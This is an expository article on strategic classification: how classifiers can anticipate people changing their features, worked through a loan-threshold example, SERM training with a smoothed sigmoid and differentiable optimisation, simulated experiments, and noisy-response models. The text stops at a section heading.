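# Training a classifier through a model of how people respond to it

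## Classifiers that people can see and react to

Strategic classification is the problem of learning a classifier when people can see the rule and then change their features, with some effort or expense. A classifier is a rule that takes a description of a case and returns one of two decisions, such as granting or refusing a loan. Institutions usually get such rules from machine learning. They collect past cases with known outcomes and search for the rule that would have sorted most of them correctly. This search only makes sense if future cases resemble past ones, but applicants who want a particular decision and know something about the rule have a reason to look different from earlier applicants.

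Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, named the problem and gave it the form that most later work uses. They open with an example from school admissions. A student's success correlates strongly with the number of books in the parents' home, so in theory an admissions office could learn a good deal by counting them. But books are cheap, and parents who find out that the count matters can buy many that no one reads. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

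Some real scoring rules are partly public. FICO, whose credit scores nearly all lenders in the United States use, tells consumers roughly what goes into them: 35% payment history, 30% amounts owed, 15% length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of credit types. People also react to rules that nobody has published. Research described by the Rotterdam School of Management (2025) found that job candidates play up their analytical side and play down their intuition when they know that artificial intelligence, rather than a human recruiter, will assess them. They do this because they believe an AI assessor rewards analysis, and that belief may be wrong.

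An institution can wait for such reactions and retrain on the resulting data, or it can try to anticipate them. Some training methods include a model of how people respond in the training objective, so that training adjusts the classifier partly for its effect on what people do. Seeing how this works requires understanding the underlying game.

### The game

A person has features x, which are the numbers the institution looks at, such as income or number of open credit lines. The person also has a label y, which is what the institution wants to know, such as whether the applicant would repay. The label is usually coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no. A classifier h takes the features and returns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject).

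The cost function c(x, x′) measures the money, time or effort needed to change one's features from x to x′. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025), in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, list the two properties that researchers normally require of it: keeping the same features has zero cost, and a direct change never has a higher cost than the same change made in two stages. Two families of cost function dominate the literature, according to Podimata's (2025) survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*. In the first, the cost is proportional to the distance between x and x′. In the second, each set of features has its own cost, and the cost of a change is the difference between the two. For example, the cost of going from 50 books to 100 is the price of 50 more books.

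A person's best response is the feature change that gives the most benefit from the decision minus the cost of changing. In symbols, someone who starts at x presents the features

Δ(x) = argmax over x′ of [ h(x′) − c(x, x′) ],

where "argmax over x′" means the value of x′ that makes the bracket as large as possible.

The institution first commits to a classifier and publishes it. People then look at the classifier and their own features, and respond. Economists call a game with this order of play a Stackelberg game, with the first mover as leader and the second as follower. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) had already treated email spam this way, with the email provider committing to a filter and senders then designing messages to get through it. To solve the game, the institution works backwards, first determining how people would respond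 to each classifier it might publish and then picking the classifier that does best given those responses.

"Best" here means highest strategic accuracy, which is accuracy after people have responded. People want to be accepted at low cost. These aims only partly conflict. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a good student getting into a good college, which suits both sides. For the same reason, Brückner and Scheffer argue against simply assuming an opponent who wants to do as much damage as possible, because a learner who prepares for that opponent is often too pessimistic.

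The learner trains on past cases with their original features and labels, but when it makes decisions, it has only the features people choose to present. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) observe in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* that an institution that knew everyone's original features could ignore any changes people made to them, so people would have no reason to make them.

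The setting is idealised in several respects. For example, it assumes that people know the rule fully, which Podimata notes is seldom true. This assumption is best read as a worst case for the institution. Hardt and colleagues doubt that keeping the rule secret would work, because details leak, outsiders can infer a good deal from the decisions, and the law requires transparency in some applications of public interest.

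The assumption that the institution moves first can fail too. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the order depends on how often each side updates. If a provider retrains its spam filter every few hours and spammers revise their messages once a week, a spammer does best by anticipating the next filter, so the spammers are in effect the leaders. The standard order fits a lending policy that stays in place for months much better than it fits a platform that retrains continuously.

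### Why nobody pays more than 2

Decisions are coded as −1 and +1, so a rejected person who wins acceptance gains 2, and no move that costs more than 2 is worth making. If a move costs exactly 2, the person is indifferent, and Hardt and colleagues assume that indifferent people stay where they are. People whom the classifier already accepts have nothing to gain by moving, so they also stay.

This makes the best response much simpler than it looks in the formula. A rejected person finds the lowest-cost set of features that the classifier would accept, adopts it if the cost is below 2, and otherwise does nothing. Nobody moves part of the way, because under a yes-or-no decision there is no benefit to getting closer to acceptance without reaching it.

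The number itself is arbitrary, because people's behavior depends only on how the cost of moving compares with the value of the decision. Levanon and Rosenfeld rewrite the problem with a benefit of 1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection, and half the original cost, and people behave exactly as before. If a loan is worth $10,000 to an applicant, a cost of 2 on the original scale stands for $10,000, and each unit of cost for $5,000.

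### A bank with one threshold

For example, a bank describes each applicant by a single score x, and applicants' scores are spread evenly between −5 and 5. An applicant is creditworthy when x is at least 0. The bank chooses a threshold t and accepts everyone who presents a score of at least t. Applicants can change their scores, but doing so reduces their utility by the distance moved.

If nobody reacted, the best threshold would be t = 0, which would produce no errors. When people do react, an applicant whose score is less than 2 below t can reach the threshold for less than the loan is worth. They move exactly to t, because going further costs more with no added benefit. The bank therefore accepts everyone whose original score is between t − 2 and t, so its published threshold of t has the effect of a threshold of t − 2 on original scores.

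The errors follow directly. The bank should accept people from 0 upwards and in fact accepts people from t − 2 upwards, so it gets wrong everyone whose original score lies between those two numbers. That stretch has length |t − 2|. Scores cover a range of length 10, and hence

error after people respond = |t − 2| / 10

for any threshold between −3 and 7. At t = 0 the error is 20%: applicants with scores between −2 and 0 all move up to 0 and get loans that they will not repay. At t = 2 the error is zero. The people who move are now those between 0 and 2, every one of them creditworthy, and an applicant just below 0 would have to pay slightly more than 2 to join them.

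| Threshold t | Error if nobody moved | Original scores of those who move | Error after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −2 to 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | −1 to 1 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 15% | −0.5 to 1.5 | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 0 to 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 1 to 3 | 10% |

The threshold of 2 misclassifies one applicant in five on the original data. It has perfect strategic accuracy only because creditworthy people between 0 and 2 spend resources to get over it, a simple case of what the literature calls social burden.

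The example is easier than real cases in one way, since a single number determines who is creditworthy and so perfect accuracy is possible. The shift in the threshold, however, is quite general. Linear classifiers draw a flat boundary through any number of features. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) describes the known result that, when the cost of changing features is the distance moved, best responses shift this effective boundary by exactly the farthest distance people are willing to move. When the boundary is curved, best responses can also change its shape.

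### Data that depend on the classifier

The bank's threshold changes the data the bank later collects. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict, and strategic classification is a special case. Three of the paper's terms, slightly shortened here, are used throughout the subject.

The distribution map is the function from a classifier to the data distribution that results from deploying it. In the loan example, it maps a threshold t to the original even spread of scores, except that everyone who scored between t − 2 and t now scores t.

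A classifier is stable if it is already the best fit to the data that result from its use. An institution that retrains on those data has no reason to change the classifier.

An optimal classifier has the lowest loss on the data it brings about, where loss is whatever measure of error the learner uses. Finding one requires comparing classifiers that are each evaluated on different data.

Perdomo and colleagues show that neither stability nor optimality implies the other, and the bank's example shows that a stable threshold need not be optimal. If the bank sets t = 1.5, the fifth of applicants with original scores between −0.5 and 1.5 move to exactly 1.5. A quarter of them will not repay, which gives the 5% error in the table. This threshold is stable because no other threshold would do better on the resulting data. Raising it would turn away the whole cluster at 1.5, including the three quarters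 who would repay, and increase the error to at least 15%. Lowering it a little would change nothing, because nobody now has a score just below 1.5, and lowering it past −0.5 would let in more people who will default. Every threshold from 1 to 2 is stable for the same reason, but only t = 2 is optimal.

The bank at 1.5 would see no sign of its mistake. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that an institution can check for stability with data from the classifier it has deployed, but to check for optimality it must know how every other classifier would perform on the data that classifier would produce. A model of how people respond is one way to learn this without deploying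 each candidate. In strategic classification, the optimal classifier is also the leader's solution to the Stackelberg game.

### Gaming and improvement

So far we have assumed that an applicant who moves from −1 to the threshold remains a bad risk, and our conclusions depend heavily on this assumption.

People who change their features in response to a classifier are improving if the change also alters their true label, and gaming if it does not. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, illustrate the distinction with a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Some applicants learn of this and contribute more. If writing open-source code makes people better engineers, these applicants have improved. If skilled engineers just tend to contribute more, the applicants' extra contributions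 leave their skill unchanged, and they have gamed the screen. The behaviour is the same in both cases, and the records of past applicants may look the same too, but the direction of causation between the feature and the label differs.

Classical strategic classification treats all movement as gaming. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) belongs to a newer line of work that drops this assumption. In the loan example, if raising applicants' scores made them creditworthy, the label would follow the score. At t = 0, the applicants between −2 and 0 would still move up to 0, but they would now repay. The bank's error would be zero instead of 20%, and it would not need the higher threshold. A bank that wrongly assumed gaming and chose t = 2 would also make no errors, so its accuracy figures would not reveal that a fifth of its applicants remained uncreditworthy when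 they would have improved under the lower threshold.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the words also carry a judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system, that gaming is bad and improvement is good. At t = 2 in the original example, everyone who moves is gaming by the definition above, since no label changes. Yet they are all creditworthy people who have to move to get the decision they deserve.

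### The training objective

Ordinary machine learning picks the classifier with the lowest average loss on the training data as collected. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, proposed strategic empirical risk minimisation, or SERM: training on the features people would present in response to the classifier being trained, not on their original features. Write θ for the classifier's adjustable parameters (in the loan example, just the threshold t), and ℓ for the loss on a single case. Given n past cases with features xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the objective, leaving out an optional penalty term, is

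minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( h_θ(Δ(xᵢ; θ)), yᵢ ),

where Δ(x; θ) = argmax over x′ of [ h_θ(x′) − c(x, x′) ].

SERM differs from ordinary training only in replacing xᵢ with Δ(xᵢ; θ). This means θ affects both the features people present and how those features are classified. For the bank, ordinary training minimises |t|/10 and returns a threshold of 0, while SERM minimises |t − 2|/10 and returns a threshold of 2.

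The learner does not know Δ, so it has to assume one. This assumed map, called the response model, takes a classifier and a person's original features and gives the features that person will present. In the formula above, the response model is an exact best response under a known cost function. If real applicants would accept a cost of at most 1, the bank's threshold of 2 would reject every creditworthy applicant with a score between 0 and 1, a tenth of all applicants, and the true optimum would be t = 1.

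SERM is also hard to solve because it is a bilevel problem, with one optimisation nested inside another. Each candidate classifier requires solving every person's own maximisation again. Hardt and colleagues found efficient algorithms for priced-features costs, but also proved that for general cost functions even finding an approximately optimal classifier is NP-hard, which in practice rules out any method that is fast on all cases.

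Levanon and Rosenfeld instead used gradient descent, which improves a classifier by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to lower the loss. This requires the loss to have a usable derivative, which the best response does not provide. An applicant at −1 moves 1.99 units to reach a threshold of 0.99, but does not move at all if the threshold is 1. Minimising SERM by gradient descent therefore starts with replacing that jump with a smoother response, and every such replacement is also a claim about how people behave. If the claim is good enough to train on, there is still the question of how this kind of training affects the people whose responses it takes into account.

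## Smoothing the decision so that the response has a derivative

Gradient descent requires the rate at which the loss changes as a parameter changes. To see why the best response cannot provide this rate, consider the applicant with a score of −1, who would not repay, and suppose the bank gradually raises its threshold t.

The applicant presents −1 until t passes −1, then follows the threshold up, and drops back to −1 when t reaches 1.

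| Threshold t | Presented score | Its derivative | Decision | Its derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | −1 | 0 | Accept | 0 |
| Between −1 and 1 | t | 1 | Accept | 0 |
| At 1 | Drops from almost 1 to −1 | None | Changes to reject | None |
| Above 1 | −1 | 0 | Reject | 0 |

Every derivative in the table is correct, but none of them helps the bank. The decision has a derivative of zero at both t = 0.99 and t = 0, although an increase of 0.01 would make a bad risk give up in the first case and change nothing in the second. The derivative is also zero above 1, although a low enough threshold would bring the applicant back. The only change that matters to the bank is at t = 1, where there is no derivative. The presented score has a nonzero derivative between −1 and 1, but this only reflects the applicant adjusting the score to meet the threshold.

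*Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (2019) describes the same difficulty for any procedure that returns one of finitely many answers. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it is no use for optimisation.

A smooth loss does not help by itself. Most classifiers compute a numerical score f(x) and accept when it is positive, and the loss is usually a smooth function of that score. For the bank, f(x) = x − t. An applicant who moves to the threshold has x = t and therefore a score of 0 for every t, so the loss for that applicant does not depend on t.

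The bank's error formula, |t − 2|/10, has a slope because it describes a continuous spread of applicants. If the bank trains on 1,000 applicants, the error changes in steps. Raising t from 0 to 0.1 makes about ten bad risks give up, one after another, and each lowers the error by a tenth of a percentage point. The error is flat between these steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, even though raising t toward 2 reduces the error.

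The bank could choose a single threshold by trying many values. But a linear classifier with 15 features has 16 parameters, and trying every combination of ten values for each would take 10¹⁶ evaluations.

One remedy is to keep the exact answer and make up a derivative for it, for example by drawing a continuous function through the steps. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) describes such methods as replacing the flat gradient with an "informative (but wrong) one". The other remedy is to change the problem so that its solution varies smoothly. Levanon and Rosenfeld did this in 2021 by having the modelled applicants respond to a smooth version of the decision.

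### The softened decision

The hard decision is the sign of the score: +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Levanon and Rosenfeld replace it with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs gradually from −1 to +1. For a score z, theirs is

σ*(z) = ½ √((z/τ + 1)² + 1) − ½ √((z/τ − 1)² + 1).

The temperature τ sets how gradually the curve rises. The curve is at 0 when the score is zero, 0.62 when the score equals τ, 0.87 at 2τ and 0.98 at 5τ. An applicant who clears the threshold by 1 therefore gets a soft decision of 0.62 at temperature 1 and 0.98 at temperature 0.2. The curve is steepest at the threshold, where its slope is about 0.71/τ.

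Many simpler curves have this shape, but this one has the advantage of splitting into two parts that are easy to handle separately. The first square root is convex, curving upwards like a bowl. The second has a minus sign in front of it, which makes it concave, like a dome. Concave functions are easy to maximise because a search that keeps going up cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

A modelled applicant maximises the soft decision minus the cost of moving. If the cost is convex, as distance and squared distance both are, subtracting it adds a concave term. The applicant's objective can then fail to be concave only because of the convex half of the sigmoid.

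### The convex-concave procedure

The convex-concave procedure replaces the bowl-shaped part of the objective with a straight line. *Disciplined Convex-Concave Programming* (2016), on which Levanon and Rosenfeld based their implementation, presents it as a heuristic for finding a local optimum. Other methods guarantee a global optimum but can be slow.

The procedure starts at the applicant's original features and replaces the bowl with its tangent, the straight line that touches the bowl at that point and has the same slope. A line plus some domes is concave, so a standard solver can find the maximum. The procedure then draws a new tangent at that maximum and repeats until the solution stops moving. Because a tangent to a bowl never rises above it, the simplified payoff is never higher than the smoothed payoff, and the two are equal at the current point. Any step that raises the simplified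 payoff therefore raises the smoothed payoff by at least as much.

Suppose the threshold is 0, the temperature is 1, and moving costs the square of the distance, a cost that Levanon and Rosenfeld use in many of their experiments. For the applicant at −1, the first simplified problem has its maximum at −0.78. The next two have theirs at −0.73 and −0.72, where the procedure settles. Levanon and Rosenfeld stopped it when a step was smaller than a set tolerance, and found that most runs took at most five rounds.

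### Differentiating a solution

Training also requires the derivative of this solution with respect to the classifier's parameters. Levanon and Rosenfeld compute it with a differentiable optimisation layer, a neural network component that outputs the solution to an optimisation problem. Agrawal, Amos and colleagues (2019) had built a general version for convex problems in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers*. Maximising a concave function is equivalent to minimising its negative, which is convex, so the layer also suits the last simplified problem.

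On the forward pass, when the network computes its output and loss, the layer calls an ordinary solver. On the backward pass, when the network computes derivatives, the layer differentiates the optimality conditions, the equations that any solution must satisfy, rather than retracing the solver's steps. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the choice of solver then doesn't matter, whereas differentiating through every step requires separate code for each algorithm and gives only an approximate derivative.

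With one feature and no constraints, there is only one optimality condition: the slope is zero at the top of a dome. When the threshold changes slightly, the top shifts to the new place where the slope is zero. If F(x′, t) is the applicant's payoff from presenting x′ when the threshold is t, and x* is the best x′, then

dx*/dt = − F_x′t / F_x′x′.

The numerator measures how much a change in t alters the slope, and the denominator is the curvature of the dome, so the top of a sharply curved dome barely shifts. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers in Neural Architectures* (Katyal, 2024) gives the version for many features, where a matrix replaces the curvature, and the extensions for problems with constraints.

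Curvature also explains why smoothing works. According to *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks*, a strongly concave objective, which curves downwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere, has a unique maximiser that changes continuously and has a derivative almost everywhere. Subtracting a squared-distance cost from a concave function always gives a strongly concave objective.

For the applicant who settled at −0.72, applying the formula to the smoothed payoff gives a derivative of −0.24, so raising the threshold by 0.1 would lower the score they present by about 0.024. They are well below the threshold, where the sigmoid flattens out, so a higher threshold gives them less reason to raise their score. In the hard problem this discouragement appears only as the jump at t = 1, but smoothing spreads it over a range of thresholds, where gradient descent can use it.

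The layer does not compute exactly this number because it differentiates the last simplified problem, which has the same solution as the smoothed one but a different curvature. A method can therefore find the right response but only an approximate gradient. For this applicant, treating the slope of the tangent as a constant gives a derivative of +0.03, which has the wrong sign, while including the slope's dependence on t gives −0.18.

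### The full algorithm

For a linear classifier with weights w and constant b, so that f(x) = w·x + b, training repeats these steps on one batch of past cases after another:

1. For each case, start from the person's original features.
2. Calculate the slope of the convex half of the sigmoid at the current point, and replace that half with its tangent.
3. Find the features that maximise the tangent plus the concave half, minus the cost of moving. Make these the current point.
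4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the point moves by less than the tolerance, or until 100 rounds have passed.
5. Recalculate the tangent at the final point, and pass this last concave problem to the optimisation layer. Its solution is the features that the person presents.
6. Score the presented features with the same w and b, and compute a smooth loss against the true label.
7. Differentiate the loss, using the layer's optimality conditions to find how the presented features depend on w and b.
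8. Adjust w and b to reduce the loss.

Steps 1 to 5 make up the response model, and the rest is ordinary training. The model solves a separate problem for each person, but a solver can handle a whole batch in a single call. Levanon and Rosenfeld ran all their experiments on one laptop.

### What the smoothing distorts

People in the smoothed model behave differently from people who face a yes-or-no decision. The table shows what the applicant at −1 presents when the threshold is 0, under the squared-distance cost and under the bank's original cost, which is the distance itself.

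| Response model | Cost is squared distance | Cost is distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hard decision | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1 | −0.72 | −1 |
| Temperature 0.2, true maximum | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Temperature 0.2, where the procedure stops | −0.98 | −1 |

At temperature 1, with squared distance as the cost function, the applicant moves part of the way at a cost of 0.08, and the bank still rejects them. Under a hard decision, no applicant would move if the bank would still reject them.

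With the bank's original cost, the applicant stays at −1, and no one else moves either. The soft decision rises by at most 0.71 for each unit moved, and each unit costs 1, so no move is worth its cost. If the bank chose its threshold with this response model, it would pick t = 0, the same threshold it would pick without a response model, and 20% of its real decisions would be wrong.

A temperature of 0.2 is closer to the hard decision but has its own distortions. Under the distance cost, the best response is to overshoot the threshold by 0.33, because the soft decision is still rising at the threshold. Applicants with scores between 0 and 0.33, whom the bank already accepts, would also move up. Among applicants below the threshold, only those within 1.48 of it would move, although the true limit is 2. They gain about 1.81 from the soft decision, and overshooting uses up 0.33 of that gain.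 A bank that relied on this model would set its threshold at 1.48 and have an error rate of about 5%.

However, the procedure does not find this best response. At −1 the soft decision is almost flat, so a small step up increases the cost more than the benefit, and the applicant's starting point is a local peak. Under the distance cost, only applicants within 0.33 of the threshold would start moving. Under squared distance everyone moves a little, but the applicant at −1 stops at −0.98, short of the better peak at 0.19. At temperature 1 the squared-distance problem has only one peak, so the procedure is sure to find it. Lowering the temperature makes the modelled decision more realistic but also makes the procedure more likely to miss the best response.

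Even when the temperature is fixed, training can change how sharply the modelled people react by rescaling the weights. Doubling w and b changes no hard decision, since the sign of every score stays the same, but in the smoothed problem it changes people's responses exactly as halving the temperature would. For example, under the distance cost at temperature 1, nobody in the model moves in response to a classifier with the score w(x − t) if w is below about 1.4, even though real applicants would respond to the same threshold whatever the value of w.

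Smoothing errors can also be systematic. In *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection*, Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues (2024) used a similar approach for people deciding whether to apply for a job. Candidates in their model apply if the classifier's precision for their group is high enough, where precision is the share of people passing the screen who are qualified. To get a derivative, they first replaced each yes-or-no prediction with a number between 0 and 1. This reduced the count of qualified people who pass, so the estimated precision was too low. The bias grew as the classifier became more accurate, so the smoothed model discouraged applications from the groups that the classifier judged most accurately. They had to add a correction based on the yes-or-no predictions.

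### Tests on simulated applicants

Levanon and Rosenfeld tested SERM on four real datasets with outcomes that people would want to influence. The data contain no actual responses to a classifier, so they simulated them, using a temperature of 1 in training and 0.2 in evaluation. The test population follows the same kind of rule as the response model, but with a sharper decision, and in the main experiments training also uses that population's true cost function. The results show how well SERM works when people respond much as its model assumes, but they are not evidence about how people behave.

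The main comparison is with a model of the same type trained in the ordinary way, on the assumption that nobody will react. The benchmark is this model's accuracy when people do not react.

The first experiment repeats one by Hardt and colleagues on identifying spammers in a social network, with 7,076 users, 15 features and equal numbers of spammers and genuine users. The original algorithm requires a linear cost, which assigns each feature a coefficient and gives a change zero cost if it does not increase the weighted sum of the features. This assumption is fragile because anyone can find a zero-cost change that leads to acceptance unless the classifier's weights point in exactly the same direction as the cost coefficients. The evaluation therefore uses a mixture of linear and squared-distance costs.

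The unprepared model is about 81% accurate without gaming and about 54% accurate with it, barely better than guessing. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm reaches about 69% when the squared part of the cost is close to zero, but drops quickly to 50% as that part grows. SERM reaches about 80% once the squared part makes up at least a fifth of the mixture.

Part of SERM's lead over the older algorithm comes from better information, since SERM trained with the cost used in the evaluation and the older algorithm could not. If local peaks had held most simulated users at their original features at temperature 0.2, the unprepared model would have kept most of its accuracy instead of collapsing. Some users may still have missed moves that would have benefited them, which would make the test easier than one with exact best responses.

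The experiments on credit-card default and card fraud used squared-distance costs and varied their size by a factor of four. SERM clearly outperformed the unprepared model on every dataset at every cost level, and came close to the benchmark.

Another experiment used a recurrent neural network to predict bankruptcy from data on 422 companies over up to 14 periods. Such a network processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier steps. A company can change its figures only for the latest period. SERM beat a recurrent network trained without accounting for such changes by roughly 15% for every length of history, and nearly matched the benchmark when the network was given at least two periods. Each test set had only about 84 companies, although the results are averages over several random splits.

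In all these experiments, the learner has a correct model of how people can move. Another experiment, with artificial data, shows what happens when that model is wrong. Each person has two features, and the second is always minus the square of the first, so everyone lies on a curve. People can move only along this curve, but the learner does not know that. The true label depends on whether the first feature is positive.

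| Training method | Accuracy after people respond |
|---|---|
| SERM, assuming people can move in any direction | 52% |
| Ordinary training, assuming nobody moves | 89% |
| SERM, with an estimate of the curve learned from data | 98% |

To get the last result, Levanon and Rosenfeld trained a separate neural network to learn the shape of the data. They then restricted each person's modelled movement to the tangent to the estimated curve at that person's position, a linear constraint that the solver can handle easily. The first result matters more for anyone who wants to use these methods. A learner with the wrong response model did far worse than one with none, and barely better than a coin toss.

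Kolkman, Athmer and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Strategic classification made practical*, reproduced the original results with the same data and settings, then tested populations in which only some people respond to the classifier. The linear models' accuracy fell in proportion to the share of people who did not respond, while the recurrent network did well whatever the share.

The bank example shows why a linear model would behave this way. The bank's threshold of 2 relies on creditworthy applicants moving up to meet it. The error is 5% if a quarter of applicants never respond and 10% if half never respond. The recurrent network avoids this loss, perhaps because its score also depends on a company's past, which no one can change.

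Levanon and Rosenfeld's other experiments cover costs that the learner does not know, costs that it can alter, and penalties that protect the people being classified.

### Why the score has to be linear

The method works only if the score is linear in the features people can change. The convex half of the sigmoid stays convex when its input is a weighted sum of those features. If the input is the output of a general neural network, the two halves may no longer be convex and concave. The tangent may then rise above the curve it replaces, and the simplified problem may no longer be concave.

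This restriction does not apply to features that people cannot change. A lender could feed an applicant's fixed history through a network of any complexity, as long as it adds the result to a weighted sum of the features that the applicant controls. The bankruptcy model has this form, with a nonlinear function of a company's past added to a linear function of its latest figures.

To use networks for features that people can change, Levanon and Rosenfeld also suggest defining movement and its cost on the network's last hidden layer instead of on the original features. They argue that this makes sense when the numbers in that layer correspond to real properties that people can alter, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that they do. An applicant can change a hidden number only indirectly, by doing something like paying off a credit card, and the cost of doing so may be very different from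 the distance that the model assumes. Methods developed since 2021, such as the one in Geary, Gao and Gouk's *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026), work with neural networks directly on the original features.

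## Smoothness that comes from people's own errors

The temperature-controlled sigmoid makes each modelled applicant respond smoothly because gradient descent needs a derivative. Whole populations may also respond smoothly in reality, which is another reason to model them that way. Applicants who face a yes-or-no decision may misjudge it by different amounts, so the population's response can change gradually even if each applicant makes an all-or-nothing choice. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues for a response model of this kind. Microfoundations are assumptions about individuals from which economists derive the behaviour of a population. The standard ones in strategic classification are that everyone knows the rule and best-responds to it exactly.

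### What exact best responses would look like

Under the standard model, a threshold leaves an empty band just below it and a spike at it. With the bank's threshold of 2, no applicants fall between 0 and 2, and a fifth of all applicants sit exactly at 2. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if costs rise with distance and the original data are continuous, a population of exact best responders either does not react at all or produces a discontinuous distribution.

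Two common refinements do not help much. Giving people different costs changes who moves, but everyone who moves still goes to the threshold. Letting people respond only approximately optimally spreads out the spike, because some overshoot, but nobody stops short, so the band stays empty.

Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for these traces in three places. One is a set of American credit scores from 2003. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) reports that lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans, on a scale from 300 to 850. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018), which uses 301,536 of these scores, notes that the scores depend partly on things people can manipulate, such as the number of open bank accounts. Yet the distribution appears continuous and covers the whole range, with no gap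 below 620.

Yelp's restaurant ratings are another case. The site rounds each average to the nearest half star, and an extra half star makes a restaurant 19% more likely to be full at peak times. An owner whose average is just below a rounding point therefore has a strong reason to post a few fake reviews. But Anderson and Magruder (2012), whose analysis Jagadeesan and colleagues cite, found no significant jump in the number of restaurants at the rounding points.

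New York's high school exit exams did produce a jump in the distribution of scores at the pass marks, but teachers caused it. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) studied exams with pass marks of 55 and 65 that teachers graded at the students' own schools. Between 2004 and 2010, teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores in core subjects that would have fallen just below a pass mark, or about 6% of all tests. Manipulation fell by about 80% in 2011, when the state ordered schools to stop re-scoring near misses, and disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading.

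After 2012, students had as much reason to pass as before, but their scores no longer bunched at the pass marks. They knew the pass mark but could not aim at it precisely, because only graders had the chart that converted answers into a final score. The teachers knew the rule and controlled the result, and they behaved much as the standard model predicts. This suggests that the model fits people with exact control over the result, who are probably rare among those being classified.

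The credit and restaurant evidence is weaker. Lenders use different cutoffs and consider other information, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, so there may be no single threshold for borrowers to bunch at. The distribution would also be smooth if nobody responded. The data are therefore evidence against a sharp response by everyone, but they do not show how large the real response is. Jagadeesan and colleagues also prove that almost any change in the distribution could result from some pattern of individual behaviour, as long as the share of positive labels stays the same. We therefore cannot tell what individuals are doing from the shape of the data alone.

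### Aiming at a slightly wrong threshold

In the noisy response model, each person best-responds to the classifier's parameters with their own random error added. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. They stand for anything that makes a response imperfect, such as a poor explanation of the classifier or limited control over one's features.

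With one threshold t, a person with error η acts as if the threshold were t + η. In the loan example, someone with an original score of x has three possibilities:

- If t + η is at or below x, they believe the bank already accepts them, and stay.
- If t + η is above x by less than 2, they move to exactly t + η.
- If t + η is above x by 2 or more, they consider the move too expensive, and stay.

To find how many people present a given score s, we add up the two ways of getting there. Some started at s and stayed, because their perceived threshold was not in the stretch of length 2 above them. Others started up to 2 below s and perceived the threshold to be exactly s. Original scores have a density of 1/10, so away from the ends of the range

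density at s = (1/10) × [1 − P(s < t + η < s + 2)] + (2/10) × b(s − t),

where b is the bell curve of the errors. Without noise, the first term is zero throughout the band below t, and the second is a spike holding a fifth of the applicants. With noise, both terms vary continuously with s and with t. The spike has become a copy of the bell curve, and people who misjudged the threshold partly fill the band.

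| Presented score | Standard model | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below the threshold | 0 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| At the threshold | Spike | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 1 above the threshold | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

At σ = 0.5 the distribution of scores still has a deep dip and a tall bump, which anyone plotting the scores would notice. If the noisy response model is right about American borrowers, either their errors are large compared with the distance they are willing to move, or few of them respond.

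The decision to give up also becomes gradual. An applicant below the threshold crosses it only if the perceived threshold is at least as high as the real one and still within reach, so η must lie between 0 and x + 2 − t. This has probability Φ((x + 2 − t)/σ) − ½, where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. For applicants who all start at −1, the share who cross is as follows.

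| Threshold t | Standard model | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 8% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Near t = 0.5, raising the threshold by 0.1 makes about 5% of the group stop crossing. Gradient descent can use this slope, which the standard model lacks.

The noise does not remove every jump. When the threshold passes −1, the group's acceptance rate drops from 100% to about 50%, because half its members do not realise they now need to move. This jump disappears only when we also average over applicants who start at different scores. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore assume a continuous population, but a finite training sample still has one jump per person.

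The share who cross cannot exceed one half, however small σ is, because half of the errors are negative. People with negative errors stop short, and their effort gains them nothing. This limit follows from the assumption that nobody allows for their own imprecision. A student who knows that the pass mark is 65 but cannot control the exact result would sensibly aim for 70, and well over half of such students might pass. Jagadeesan and colleagues considered adding noise to the result instead of the target, but rejected it because people could then end up spending more than the decision is worth.

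### Stable thresholds disappear and return

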